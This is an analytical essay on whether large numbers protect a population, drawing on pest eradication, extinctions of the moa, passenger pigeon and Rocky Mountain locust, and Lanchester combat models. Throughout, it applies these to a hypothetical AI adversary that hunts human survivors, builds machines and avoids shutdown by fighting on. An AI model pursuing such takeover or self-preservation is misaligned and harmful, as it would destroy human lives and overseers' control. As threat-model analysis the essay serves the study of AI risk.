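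The starting population still matters, because it shrinks only if *S* is more than (*g* − 1) times *N*, here more than four sterile males for every wild one. Nine million sterile males are enough to shrink any population below 2.25 million females. If there were 3 million females, the next generation would have 3.75 million and the releases would fail. A large population can therefore survive this method through size alone, but once it falls below the threshold, becoming rarer does not protect it.

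The calculation assumes that sterile males mix evenly with wild ones, that females find them equally attractive, and that no females arrive already carrying fertile eggs. The first two assumptions are optimistic, so real programmes release more males than the formula requires. The third is the earlier condition about immigration.

The New World screwworm shows how much the method can achieve and what it takes to maintain the result. This fly lays its eggs on warm-blooded animals, often in wounds, and the larvae eat the living flesh. It is a good target because a wild female mates only once, but a hard one because she may lay up to 3,000 eggs in a life of about three weeks, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*.

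Officials considered the fly eradicated from the United States in 1966, after a campaign of releasing sterile flies, but it kept coming in from the south. The country had 473 confirmed cases in 1971 and nearly 100,000 the next year. At its height in the 1960s and 1970s, the programme released 500 million sterile flies a week. The United States and its partners then pushed the fly back through Mexico and most of Central America to a barrier in the Darién Gap, the rainforest between Panama and Colombia.

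People eradicated the fly from almost an entire continent, even though it was far more numerous than goats or rabbits. Nobody had managed that with either of those animals.

But the fly survived in South America, so the barrier had to work permanently. The large plants closed once the danger had passed. David Taylor, an entomologist who had worked on the programme, told CNN he attributed the closures to "somewhat overconfidence with the success of the program". The fly crossed the barrier in 2023. By October 2026, Central America and Mexico had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*).

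The first case of the current US outbreak came on 3 June 2026. The campaign seemed to be winning at first, with 30 cases in June, 14 in July and four in August. The agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, contrasted these figures with predictions of disaster, but Taylor had warned that they probably wouldn't stay low. The total reached 128 by 12 November (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*) and 218 by 4 December. Texas Business Brief's *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas* (2026) reports that 163 of those were in Texas, including 37 in the latest week.

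Rollins had said that beating the fly back would take 400 to 500 million sterile flies a week, when the only plant in the hemisphere was producing 100 million. A second plant opened in Mexico in June, and more are planned. In Knipling's formula, *S* is too small for the present *N*. The method still works, but the people who had once paid for enough flies stopped after they had won.

### What usually saves a pest

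Money is often the first limit. Eradication costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a benefit of $100 in 30 years is worth about $6 today, so landowners tend to control the pest rather than eradicate it. Some would lose income if the pest disappeared. Australia exports feral pig meat, and recreational hunters have probably released goats so that they could hunt them.

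Any adversary with limited resources would also have to weigh the resources needed for eradication against the harm it would prevent. A farmer stops shooting rabbits when the ammunition costs more than the crops the remaining ones would eat are worth. But a few thousand human survivors might sabotage power lines or build a competing AI, so an adversary could have reason to devote far more resources to eliminating them than their numbers alone would justify.

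Concern for side effects has also protected pests. Britain's muskrat campaign trapped seven other animals, including otters and water voles, for every muskrat. When the US Navy set out to shoot the goats on San Clemente Island from helicopters, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued, and the Navy had to use only non-lethal methods, which didn't work. No court would restrain an adversary hostile to humans, but it would still want to protect whatever it needed, such as its electricity supply. This restraint would weaken as it became able to do without human workers.

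Reinvasion would help people only for a time. Survivors could move back into a region the adversary had cleared, as mink did, so the adversary might have to clear many regions at once or guard the borders between them. But if it cleared the whole planet, nobody would be left to return, because humans have no refuge outside the Earth like the one the screwworm had in South America.

Loss of interest is the least dependable protection against an opponent that intends to win, though much depends on what the opponent wants. If it wants power over the world but has no particular wish to kill everyone, it might stop once the remaining humans cause it little trouble, as most pest controllers do with pests. Humanity would then survive but still lose control.

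Even a determined adversary would have to find the last groups of people and confirm that it hadn't missed any, unless it had a method that required no searching. People can make the search much harder than goats can, because they can hide on purpose, warn one another by radio and attack whoever is hunting them. But they replace their losses more slowly. An adversary would have to remove 43% of a goat population every year to stop it growing. For a human population growing at 4% a year, which is very fast by historical standards, removing less than 4% a year would be enough.

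## Why did some very abundant species die out?

Some populations have died out without anyone planning it. When Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in the early fourteenth century, nine species of moa, giant flightless birds, lived there. Holdaway and colleagues (2014), in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa*, estimate that the country had no more than 2,000 people, about one per 100 square kilometres, when moa disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. The settlers wiped out the moa in less than 150 years by hunting them and removing their habitat.

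The researchers radiocarbon-dated 93 pieces of moa eggshell from the earliest settlement sites to find out when the hunting began. All the sites were younger than a volcanic eruption of about 1314, and nobody has found undisputed traces of people beneath its ash. They also analysed 270 dates on remains from places with no sign of human activity to find out when the moa disappeared. According to the University of Otago's account of the work, *New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population* (2014), moa disappeared from the accessible eastern lowlands 70 to 80 years after people started eating them. The last known birds lived in the mountains of the north-west and died out within about ten years of 1425.

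The number of people is harder to establish. Genetic evidence suggests about 400 founders, including 170 to 230 women. The team modelled this group's growth using rates known from other societies, with faster growth while there were still moa and seals to eat. According to Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa*, they also used the figure of about 100,000 Māori in the mid-eighteenth century. The model gives about 1,500 people at the height of the hunting and perhaps 2,500 when the last moa died.

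These estimates depend more on how long the moa lasted, which researchers disagree about, than on the number of founders. The University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand’s iconic moa* (2025) gives a range of 100 to 300 years. Growing from 400 people to 100,000 in about 430 years requires average growth of 1.3% a year, and at that rate the population would have reached about 19,000 after 300 years. Even then, New Zealand would have had only about seven people per 100 square kilometres.

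The hunting was also surprisingly light. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues, in *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence of human arrival?* (2025), modelled six species of moa and checked the results against fossils. They found that people probably took only 4–6% of the birds and 2.5–12% of the eggs each year. Feral goats could easily replace such losses, but moa lived long and had few young. In the model, moa would have survived only if the settlers had left at least half the country alone and taken no more than 1% of the birds a year.

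### The passenger pigeon

Moa bred slowly and lived on islands, but the passenger pigeon lived across eastern North America in enormous numbers. The usual estimate of three to five billion comes from eyewitness accounts of passing flocks, and a curator at London's Natural History Museum thinks some witnesses may have exaggerated. The last reliable record of a wild bird is from Ohio in March 1900. The last captive bird, Martha, died in Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914.

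The pigeon also bred slowly. Blockstein and Tordoff, in *Gone forever* (1985), describe nests with a single egg and find no evidence that any pair raised a second chick in the same year. The pigeons made up for this by nesting in colonies so large that local predators could eat only a small share of the young. One colony in Wisconsin in 1871 covered 850 square miles and held at least 135 million adults.

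With invented figures, suppose that the hawks and foxes around a colony can eat 10,000 chicks a year between them, that all the other chicks survive, and that a quarter of the adults die each year. A colony of a million pairs loses 1% of its chicks. A colony of 20,000 pairs loses half, and the remaining 10,000 exactly replace the adults that die. Any smaller colony shrinks, even if nobody shoots at it. More generally, if predators can eat *M* chicks and a share *d* of adults die each year, the colony needs at least

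*M* / (1 − 2*d*)

pairs to keep up its numbers, as long as *d* is below one half.

Ecologists call this kind of pattern the Allee effect, after the American zoologist Warder Clyde Allee. Members of a population do worse as it becomes sparse, and if the effect is strong enough, the population shrinks whenever it is below a certain size. Culled goats and pigs breed faster, so killing 99% of them is not enough to wipe them out, but it might be for a species with a strong Allee effect. Audubon's *Billions to none... the extinction of the Passenger Pigeon* quotes the biologist Paul Ehrlich making the point that people can doom a species without killing its last pair.

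Passenger pigeons' numbers protected them from hawks and foxes because those predators could eat only so much. Human hunters had no such limit once they could sell to distant cities. They learned by telegraph where the colonies were and travelled there by railway, which also carried the dead birds to market. There were never more than about 1,000 professional pigeon hunters, and there had once been at least three million birds for each of them. Up to ten million pigeons may have died at a single nesting in Michigan in 1878.

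Blockstein and Tordoff argue that killing adults alone would not have wiped out the passenger pigeon, because there were too many to catch. Hunters also took chicks from the nests, and their shooting drove parents to abandon whole colonies. This went on for about twenty years, roughly twice a pigeon's lifetime, so the old birds died with hardly any young to replace them. A large population gives very little protection against this. If no young survive, a billion birds will last only slightly longer than a thousand, because they all age at the same rate.

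The Natural History Museum gives more weight to forest loss than to hunting in explaining the passenger pigeon's extinction. Stanton (2014), in *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, tested both explanations with 6,000 versions of a population model. The population fell to 1,000 females in only 467 versions, all of which included commercial hunting. Clearing forest roughly halved the number of birds the land could support but had little effect on whether the population fell that far. This is better evidence than a general ranking of causes because Stanton varied hunting and habitat separately, though nobody knows exactly how many birds the hunters killed.

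Even in those 467 versions, fewer than 5% of the runs ended in extinction by 1900. This gives some support to the argument that numbers protect, since such a large population usually survived the simulated century. But Stanton had no data for modelling an Allee effect, and without one the model probably underestimates the risk of extinction.

She also applied the modern criteria for listing threatened species to the runs that ended in extinction. On average, the pigeon would have counted as threatened for 43 years before it died out, almost always because of how fast it was declining rather than how few were left. In the early 1870s there were still hundreds of millions of pigeons, and Michigan farmers regarded them as pests. The last known attempt to nest in a colony came in 1887.

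Researchers disagree about why the last passenger pigeons failed to recover. The biologist Tim Halliday proposed in 1980 that the birds would breed only in a large colony. Blockstein and Tordoff reply that some had always nested alone or in small groups, that captive pairs had bred, and that many of the last birds shot were young. They think predators ate most of the eggs and chicks, which were easy to find in open nests. Both explanations involve an Allee effect, but Blockstein and Tordoff's better accounts for the young birds.

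Researchers also dispute the species' earlier history. Hung and colleagues, in *Drastic population fluctuations explain the rapid extinction of the passenger pigeon* (2014), used genetic and ecological evidence to argue that its numbers had always swung widely, which could have made it more vulnerable to hunting. Murray, Soares and colleagues, in *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity* (2017), compared DNA from 41 birds and found that the population had been stable for the previous 20,000 years. They attribute the pigeon's low genetic diversity to natural selection, which works more efficiently in large populations. If they are right, 20,000 years of stability did not protect the pigeon from hunters who had railways.

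### The locust's breeding grounds

The Rocky Mountain locust was far more numerous. In 1875 Albert Child, a physician in Nebraska, estimated that one swarm covered 198,000 square miles, an area larger than California. He multiplied the swarm's speed by the time it took to pass, so the figure is rough. Estimates of the number of insects in the swarm range from 3.5 to 12.5 trillion. Less than thirty years later the species had apparently died out. Animal Diversity Web's *Melanoplus spretus* dates the last living specimen to 1902, while other accounts give 1904.

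Anatomy and DNA have shown that the Rocky Mountain locust was a separate species. Before this was settled, some entomologists suspected that it had not died out and was only the swarming form of a grasshopper that still exists. Jeffrey Lockwood searched glaciers for bodies, and after four years he found about 130 largely intact ones in Wyoming, as he described in High Country News.

According to Lockwood, the locust disappeared because settlers took over the valleys where it bred. It spread over the plains during outbreaks but otherwise bred in the river valleys of the Rocky Mountains. Settlers ploughed these valleys, diverted the streams, brought in cattle and got rid of the beavers. Lockwood writes that they "unknowingly wiped out locust sanctuaries" (quoted in Mental Floss' *The Locust that Ate the American West*).

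The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody proposed this theory until long after the locust had died out. Other proposed causes include the loss of the bison and the planting of alfalfa, which stunts young locusts. If Lockwood is right, trillions of insects depended on a small area that farmers could plough up without having to fight the swarms. The extinction would then have been a common-cause failure, like the flood in the generators' basement. The pigeons had a similar weakness, because in spring the whole species gathered into fewer than a dozen groups.

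### Species that thrive beside people

Rats and cockroaches have done well despite heavy poisoning. The table compares them with the three extinct species and with humans.

| Species | Breeding | Hiding | Food | Effect of the stronger species on habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moa | Slow | Poor | Plants | People cleared it |
| Passenger pigeon | Slow | Poor | Mainly tree nuts when nesting | People cleared much of it |
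| Rocky Mountain locust | Fast | Eggs in soil | Many plants | People farmed its breeding grounds |
| Rats | Fast | Good | Almost anything | People provide it |
| Cockroaches | Fast | Good | Almost anything | People provide it |
| Humans | Slow | Good if they try | Almost anything, but mostly farmed | Unknown |

Body size matters partly because large animals tend to breed slowly, and partly because they are easier to find and more rewarding to hunt. A moa could feed many people, while a rat is hardly worth hunting. But small size and fast breeding didn't save the locust once it had lost its breeding grounds.

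Habitat may be the most important difference. Rats live in the buildings, drains and grain stores that people make, so people can't easily take their habitat away. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* describes how settlers in the eastern Pacific brought Polynesian rats with them. The voyages that led to the moa's extinction therefore gave the rats new islands to live on. Bird extinctions in the region peaked around 1300, when the worldwide rate reached about 80 times its natural level.

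Moa, pigeons and locusts are a biased sample, because people remember them for their surprising extinctions. The international Red List covers roughly 11,200 bird species and records 164 of them, about 1.5%, as extinct since 1500. Most bird extinctions in that period were on islands, and the typical abundant species on a continent has survived contact with humans. The recorded total is too low, however, because many island birds died out before anyone described them. People also did not want to exterminate most of the birds that survived, so the birds' survival is weak evidence about an adversary that wants to exterminate its opponent.

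### How humans compare

Humans breed at a rate much closer to that of moa than of rats. World population growth peaked at roughly 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. Offsetting even the peak rate in a population of 8.2 billion would take 164 million extra deaths a year, more than ten times the annual toll of the Second World War. But if births stopped everywhere, the last people would die within about 120 years, regardless of the starting population.

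People also depend on particular places. Most eat food from farmland they have never seen, and few could feed themselves if that food stopped arriving. An adversary that wanted the land, water or electricity for something else could cause the population to collapse without hunting anyone, much as the settlers did with the locust.

The settlers who wiped out the moa are a more hopeful example for humans. About 400 of them arrived in an unfamiliar country with stone tools, and four centuries later their descendants numbered 100,000. Humans clearly don't need a population of millions to breed, though a small group would lose much of the technology that depends on specialists. Humans are also spread across the continents, live in almost every climate, and can change what they eat, so ploughing a few valleys would not wipe them out.

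Humans can also recognise a threat, and can warn one another in minutes. The moa had no experience of human hunters, and Science News reports that the South Island birds were gone within five moa generations, too fast to evolve defences. But recognising a threat helps only if people then act on it effectively. Several states passed laws to protect the pigeon in the 1870s and 1880s, for example, but hunters largely ignored them.

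Because people are flexible, it is hard to push their numbers into decline everywhere at once, but they breed slowly, so a decline is hard to reverse. Their flexibility would almost certainly be enough to protect them against an opponent no more capable than a hawk or a fox. A more capable adversary might learn new ways of hunting people faster than people learned to avoid them, which is roughly the advantage that people had over the moa.

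The comparison with rats gives the weaker party reason to hope it will survive, but no reason to hope it will keep control. Rats flourish in cities but have no influence over what people build or where they put down poison.

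## Can greater numbers beat greater skill in a fight?

Unlike moa, passenger pigeons and locusts facing people, people could fight back against an adversary. Whether many weak fighters can beat a few strong ones depends partly on how they fight. Between 1914 and 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described two extreme cases with simple equations, and M. Osipov published similar equations in Russia in 1915.

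### Lanchester's two laws

In one case, everyone can fire at everyone. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers on the two sides, and let α and β be their skill, meaning how many opponents one fighter puts out of action per hour. Each side then loses fighters in proportion to the number of opponents shooting at it:

d*A*/d*t* = −β*B*

d*B*/d*t* = −α*A*

Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging gives α*A* d*A* = β*B* d*B*. Integrating both sides shows that the quantity

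α*A*² − β*B*²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts out positive, *A* can't reach zero, so side A wins. A side's strength is therefore its skill multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives the square law its name. Numbers count twice because a larger side fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets, so each of its members comes under less fire.

The other case is a series of duels. If only one fighter at a time can attack each opponent, the rest of the larger side has to wait. With *D* duels going on, side A loses β*D* fighters an hour and side B loses α*D*, so α*A* − β*B* stays constant. A side's strength is now its skill multiplied by its numbers, which is the linear law.

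Suppose 1,000 fighters of skill 1 meet 300 fighters of skill 10. Under the square law, the larger side has a strength of 1 × 1,000² = 1,000,000 and the smaller side 10 × 300² = 900,000. The larger side wins with √100,000, or about 316, fighters left. Under the linear law, the strengths are 1,000 and 3,000, so the smaller side wins. It kills ten opponents for each fighter it loses, which leaves it with 200.

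The square-law battle is close, and another 17 skilled fighters would have reversed the result. But a bigger difference in numbers is much harder to overcome. To beat a side ten times as large, fighters need more than ten times the skill under the linear law and more than 100 times under the square law. Against a side 1,000 times as large, those thresholds rise to 1,000 times and a million times.

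### When each law applies

The linear law also applies when artillery shells a wood without seeing the enemy, as MacKay (2005) explains in *Lanchester combat models*. If there are twice as many soldiers in the wood, the same shells hit twice as many of them, so being in a larger force no longer makes each soldier less likely to be hit.

The larger side also gets the full benefit of the square law only if all of it fights at once. If the 1,000 fight as two groups of 500, one after the other, the 300 win with 200 left, even though each fight follows the square law. MacKay shows that splitting a force into *n* equal parts that fight one after another divides its strength by *n*. A population that fought an adversary town by town would lose much of the benefit of its size.

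Members of a large crowd can also obstruct one another. MacKay models a few highly skilled fighters facing so many opponents that the crowd can't use its numerical advantage. The skilled fighters find targets easily at first and less easily as the crowd thins, while they lose a constant share of their remaining number. With the figures above, the 1,000 are down to about 223 by the time the 300 are down to 150. The 150 then win even if the rest of the battle follows the square law.

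In *Fighting Asymmetric Wars* (2002), Bellany applies this to armies with better weapons. If a machine gun is as deadly as 25 rifles and both sides aim, it takes 200 machine-gunners to match 1,000 riflemen, because five riflemen can fire at each gunner. At long range, where both sides fire at positions instead of at people, 40 gunners are enough. So the better-armed side should keep its distance, while the more numerous side should get close, in daylight and with little cover. But fighting at a distance uses a great deal of ammunition, kills more civilians by mistake and seldom produces a clear victory.

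A more capable adversary would be better at choosing when and where to fight, so it could probably arrange fights that follow something closer to the linear law. Greater numbers would still help people, but people would lose the extra advantage that comes from squaring their numbers.

### Fighters hidden among civilians

Guerrilla wars mix the two cases. Guerrillas can see soldiers and aim at them, but the soldiers often can't tell guerrillas from civilians. Deitchman put this into equations in 1962, in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*. Kress (2014), in *Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies*, gives them for *G* government soldiers and *I* insurgents in a population of *P*:

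d*G*/d*t* = −α*I*

d*I*/d*t* = −γ*G* × *I*/*P*

Here α is an insurgent's skill, γ is a soldier's, and *I*/*P* is the chance that a shot at a random member of the population hits an insurgent. The same method as before shows that the insurgents win if

2α*PI* > γ*G*²

If both sides are equally skilled, 51 insurgents hidden among a million people could beat 10,000 soldiers who fire at random. Among 100,000 people, just over 500 insurgents would be needed. These figures are extreme because real soldiers don't fire at random. But they show that a large population could protect its fighters by hiding them, even if nearly everyone else stayed out of the fight.

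This protection depends on how much the adversary knows. If soldiers could identify every insurgent, the square law would apply again and the 51 would have no chance. Kress writes that perfect targeting would eradicate the insurgents "in no time". Under his assumptions, a government with imperfect information can at best contain them, partly because killing civilians by mistake brings the insurgents new recruits. An adversary that could watch everyone closely might remove most of this protection. One that wanted everyone dead wouldn't need to tell insurgents from civilians. Civilians would still draw most of its fire, but it would have no reason to consider their deaths mistakes.

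### Battles between animals

With ants, researchers can vary numbers, skill and terrain separately. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (Lymbery, Webber and Didham, 2023) tested whether cluttered ground helps the stronger fighters. The researchers began with the video game Age of Empires II, where a small army of strong knights could beat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on open ground. Nine knights could kill up to 70 where water barriers kept the swordsmen from surrounding them.

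The team then put 20 Australian meat ants against up to 200 Argentine ants, which are about a quarter as long. *Ant warfare* describes battles in bare plastic containers and in containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died among the strips, as Lanchester's laws predict.

But the more numerous side never won. According to Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles*, the meat ants killed every Argentine ant in every battle, even when outnumbered ten to one. To win at those odds, a meat ant would need more than 100 times an Argentine ant's skill under the square law, or more than ten times under the linear law. The experiment is good evidence that terrain matters, but it doesn't show how closely either law describes the fighting.

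In *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat*, Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of numbers alone by staging 27 battles in petri dishes between termite workers of the same species but different colonies. The groups fought 40 against 10, 25 against 25 or 10 against 40. The larger group had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. Videos also didn't show the behaviour that Lanchester's explanation requires. Instead, each termite killed more effectively when it had nestmates around it.

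*Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* (Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, 2003) had already given reasons to expect numbers to count for less among animals. Shooting well doesn't stop incoming bullets, but an ant's strength makes it harder to kill as well as better at killing. A tenth attacker on the same opponent also probably adds less than the second did. If skill protects a fighter as much as it harms opponents, and the linear law otherwise holds, a side's strength is its numbers multiplied by the square of its skill. The 300 would then beat the 1,000 with 290 left. This may be the better model for an adversary whose planning helps it avoid losses as well as inflict them.

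When groups of the same species fight, the larger one usually wins. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, a review, finds few exceptions. One is the vervet monkey, whose larger groups spread out more, and more spread-out groups are less likely to win. Spreading out may therefore help people survive an attack but make it harder for them to fight together. Experience also matters. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) analysed 19 years of fights between groups of banded mongooses and found that the number of males and the age of the oldest male had the most influence on which group won.

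### Historical battles

The square law's best-known success is the battle of Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from about 21,500 Japanese defenders in 1945. In *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, Engel (1954) found, judging by eye, that the law matched the number of American troops in action over the 36 days of fighting. In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, Stymfal (2022) measured the match and also tried other laws, including a "log law" in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers.

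The table gives the R² of each law, where 1 is a perfect fit. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) summarises the earlier studies that produced the figures for Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between German and Soviet forces, and for the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. "Weighted forces" combines soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one number.

| Battle | Square law | Linear law | Log law |
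|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American troops | 0.994 | 0.903 | 0.941 |
| Kursk, troops fighting each day | 0.289 | 0.622 | 0.535 |
| Kursk, weighted forces | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Ardennes, weighted forces | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

The Iwo Jima result is weaker evidence than it looks. Stymfal compared the laws with the number of troops still in action, a running total that even a rough formula can match, whereas the Kursk studies analysed daily losses. The daily Japanese numbers also came from the model itself. All three laws fitted well, but the best-fitting square law makes each Japanese soldier about five times as effective as each American, while the best-fitting linear law makes them about equal. So the battle can't be used to work out how much skill it takes to make up for smaller numbers.

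Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, conclude that none of the Lanchester laws fits Kursk and the Ardennes well or does consistently better than the others. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, also rejects both of Lanchester's laws for the Ardennes. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, find that a square law with constant skill does not fit the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War well.

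One study improved the fit for Kursk to an R² of about 0.8 by treating four phases of the battle separately, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal. But using the average losses in each phase, without any information about the size of either force, fit just as well. Lanchester's equations assume that more soldiers fire more shots, but Pincombe and colleagues found that for most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day was unrelated to how many soldiers they had. This may explain why including force sizes did not improve the fit.

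MacKay expects Lanchester's model to fit battle records poorly, because a battle that met its assumptions would be a constant slaughter in which few people could keep accurate records. Good records are more likely to describe a series of small engagements. He also reports Hartley's analysis of many battles, which implies that a side's strength rises with its numbers to the power of about 0.7. If that is right, doubling a side's skill helps more than doubling its numbers. But the best-fitting exponent varies so much between battles that MacKay thinks such formulas are of little use for predicting the next one.

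Lanchester's laws help explain why concentration and terrain matter. But humans have little reason, based on the evidence, to expect their strength to grow with the square of their numbers.

### Replacing losses

A side can lose most of its battles and still win a war if it can replace its losses for longer than its opponent can. Whether it can do this depends on the exchange ratio, the number of fighters it loses for each opponent it removes.

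Suppose a million people fight 50,000 machines and lose ten people for each machine they destroy. If neither side replaces its losses, the people win with 500,000 left. Now suppose they destroy 30,000 machines a year while the adversary builds 20,000. The number of machines falls by only 10,000 a year, so the machines would last five years. The people lose 300,000 a year, so they would last just over three years. If 300,000 recruits joined them each year, they would win after five years, having lost 1.5 million. A large population would help by supplying those recruits. But if the adversary built 30,000 machines a year, the people would have to destroy more than 30,000 a year to reduce the number of machines.

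The United States tried to win in Vietnam by attrition. General William Westmoreland hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the communist forces would lose soldiers faster than they could replace them. Vietnam's government later put the communist dead at 1.1 million, about 19 for each of the 58,000 Americans who died. Counting South Vietnamese soldiers as well, the ratio was three or four to one. The communist side kept replacing its losses, and American combat forces left in 1973.

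### Willingness to keep going

The Americans withdrew from Vietnam while they still had soldiers to send. In 1974, the biologist John Maynard Smith used a model called the war of attrition to analyse contests that end because one side gives up. In the model, two animals compete for a prize, such as a piece of food, by waiting for the other to leave. Both lose something every minute they wait, and the one that stays longer gets the prize, regardless of how well either can fight.

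Suppose each animal gains *V* if it wins the prize and loses 1 for every minute it waits. An animal that always waited for the same time would lose to a rival that waited slightly longer. The stable strategy is to choose a waiting time at random, so that the chance of still being there after *t* minutes is exp(−*t*/*V*). If both animals do this, each wins half the time and loses *V*/2 on average by waiting, so its average net gain is zero.

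The situation changes if one side can bear losses more easily. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both sides, but one loses 1 for each month it waits and the other loses 10. The first could hold out for 100 months before its losses exceeded the prize's value, and the second for only ten. If both sides know this, the side that loses faster has no reason to start. A large population might bear a given number of deaths more easily than a small one, but a small population that cared more about the outcome could still outlast it.

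In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack explained how weaker opponents had defeated powerful states. The Algerian and Vietnamese fighters could not invade France or the United States, or destroy their armies. But they were fighting for their own countries, while their opponents' survival was never in danger. As the costs rose, people in the stronger country turned against the war until its government gave up.

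In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft puts more weight on strategy. He studied two centuries of conflicts between strong and weak sides and found that the strong side won about three-quarters of the time when both fought the same way, such as one regular army against another. When they fought in opposite ways, such as guerrillas against a regular army, the weak side won more than 60% of the time. He argues that these wars last longer, which gives political opposition time to grow in the stronger country.

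Neither explanation requires the weaker side to have more people. Arreguín-Toft measured strength by population and armed forces, so the weaker sides in his study generally had fewer people. The United States had about ten times as many people as North Vietnam. These wars are good evidence that a weaker side can outlast a stronger one, but they offer little evidence that its numbers are the reason. North Vietnam needed enough people to replace its losses and an opponent that would eventually stop fighting.

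Some opponents kept fighting until they won. In the Boer War of 1899–1902, British forces burned farms in southern Africa and held families in camps, where tens of thousands of people died, and the Boer guerrillas eventually surrendered.

### An adversary that builds its replacements

Bellany notes that the public in modern countries tolerates few casualties, even among professional soldiers. An AI adversary might have no public to grow tired of the war, and it might also have no safe way to withdraw. The United States could leave Vietnam without putting itself in danger, but an AI that stopped fighting might expect people to shut it down. It would then have as much at stake as they did, and the weaker side would lose the advantage Mack describes.

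Losses could still matter to such an adversary, because each machine it built would use metal, energy and time that it could have used for something else. If it wanted other things more than victory, and trusted people not to attack it afterwards, it might settle rather than keep losing machines in a long fight. People facing extinction would have every reason to keep fighting, but their determination would help only if they could keep inflicting losses.

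Engel's equations for Iwo Jima included a term for American reinforcements, and a similar term can represent an adversary's factories. If the factories build *m* machines a year and each person fighting destroys α machines a year on average, the number of machines falls only while more than *m*/α people are fighting. For example, if the factories build 100,000 machines a year and every 100 people destroy one machine a year, it would take 10 million people just to stop the number of machines from rising.

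Humans take nearly two decades to raise a new adult, though a population of billions would already have many adults to draw on. When a soldier dies, years of experience are lost, whereas a destroyed machine's software might survive in other copies. An adversary that could expand its factories during the war would gain more from a long stalemate than people would.

People would therefore do better to attack the factories, mines and power supplies than to destroy machines one at a time. Closing a factory that makes 10,000 machines a year deprives the adversary of that many machines every year until it builds another. Even a small group might do this if it could find the factory and get past its defences. The adversary could respond by spreading production over many sites, so that losing one would do less damage.

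## Must the attacker defeat every target or only one?

Spreading production over many sites protects the defender only if each site can make whole machines. If each site makes a different part, losing any one stops production, so every extra site gives the attacker another way to stop it.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer named these two situations in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), while studying how communities provide things that everyone shares. In his weakest-link case, the smallest contribution decides the result. His example was a round island where each family builds the dike along its own land, so the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution matters, as when several teams look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

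A best-shot defence succeeds if at least one target survives, while a weakest-link defence fails if any target falls. After a bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in the 1980s, the Irish Republican Army told the British government, "We only have to be lucky once." *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2009) quotes this statement as an example of the weakest-link problem.

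Suppose an adversary attacks 50 refuges once each, with a 90% chance of destroying any one of them, and the defenders survive if at least one refuge does. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 50 fall is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Now suppose the defenders must guard 50 sites, each 99% secure, and lose if any one is breached. The chance of at least one breach, again assuming independence, is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The defenders with refuges are much safer, even though each refuge is far more likely to fall than each guarded site.

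| Number of targets | Chance that every refuge falls | Chance that at least one site falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 35% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | over 99.99% |

Shared weaknesses change these figures in opposite directions. If a single method has a 5% chance of destroying all 50 refuges, the chance of losing them all rises from 0.5% to about 5.5%. But if the 50 guarded sites all hold or fall together, the chance of failure drops from 39% to 1%.

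### Attacking again

The adversary in this example gets only one attempt at each refuge. If it can find the survivors and attack them again with the same chance of success, a refuge has a 1% chance of lasting two rounds and a 0.1% chance of lasting three. With *n* refuges, the chance that all have fallen after *k* rounds is

(1 − 0.1ᵏ)ⁿ

For 50 refuges, that is about 61% after two rounds and 95% after three. With 500 refuges, the adversary needs three rounds to reach 61% and four to reach 95%. Having ten times as many refuges therefore delays it by only one round, for the same reason that a population a thousand times larger lasts only a little longer in a steady decline.

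Hiding can help much more, depending on how long it lasts. If the adversary has an even chance of finding any given survivor in each round, it needs 12 rounds to have a 95% chance of destroying all 50 refuges. But if each refuge has a one in ten chance of being somewhere the adversary will never find, the adversary's chance of destroying them all never rises above 0.5%, however often it attacks. A capable adversary would keep improving its search, though, so people could not count on any hiding place lasting.

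Survivors could also move, so that the adversary had to start its search again, or they could split up and found new refuges. If one refuge in ten survives each round, each surviving refuge must on average found nine more before the next attack to keep the number steady. Anything that delayed the next attack would therefore help the survivors, but travelling to a new refuge might reveal where they were.

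### Choosing where to fight

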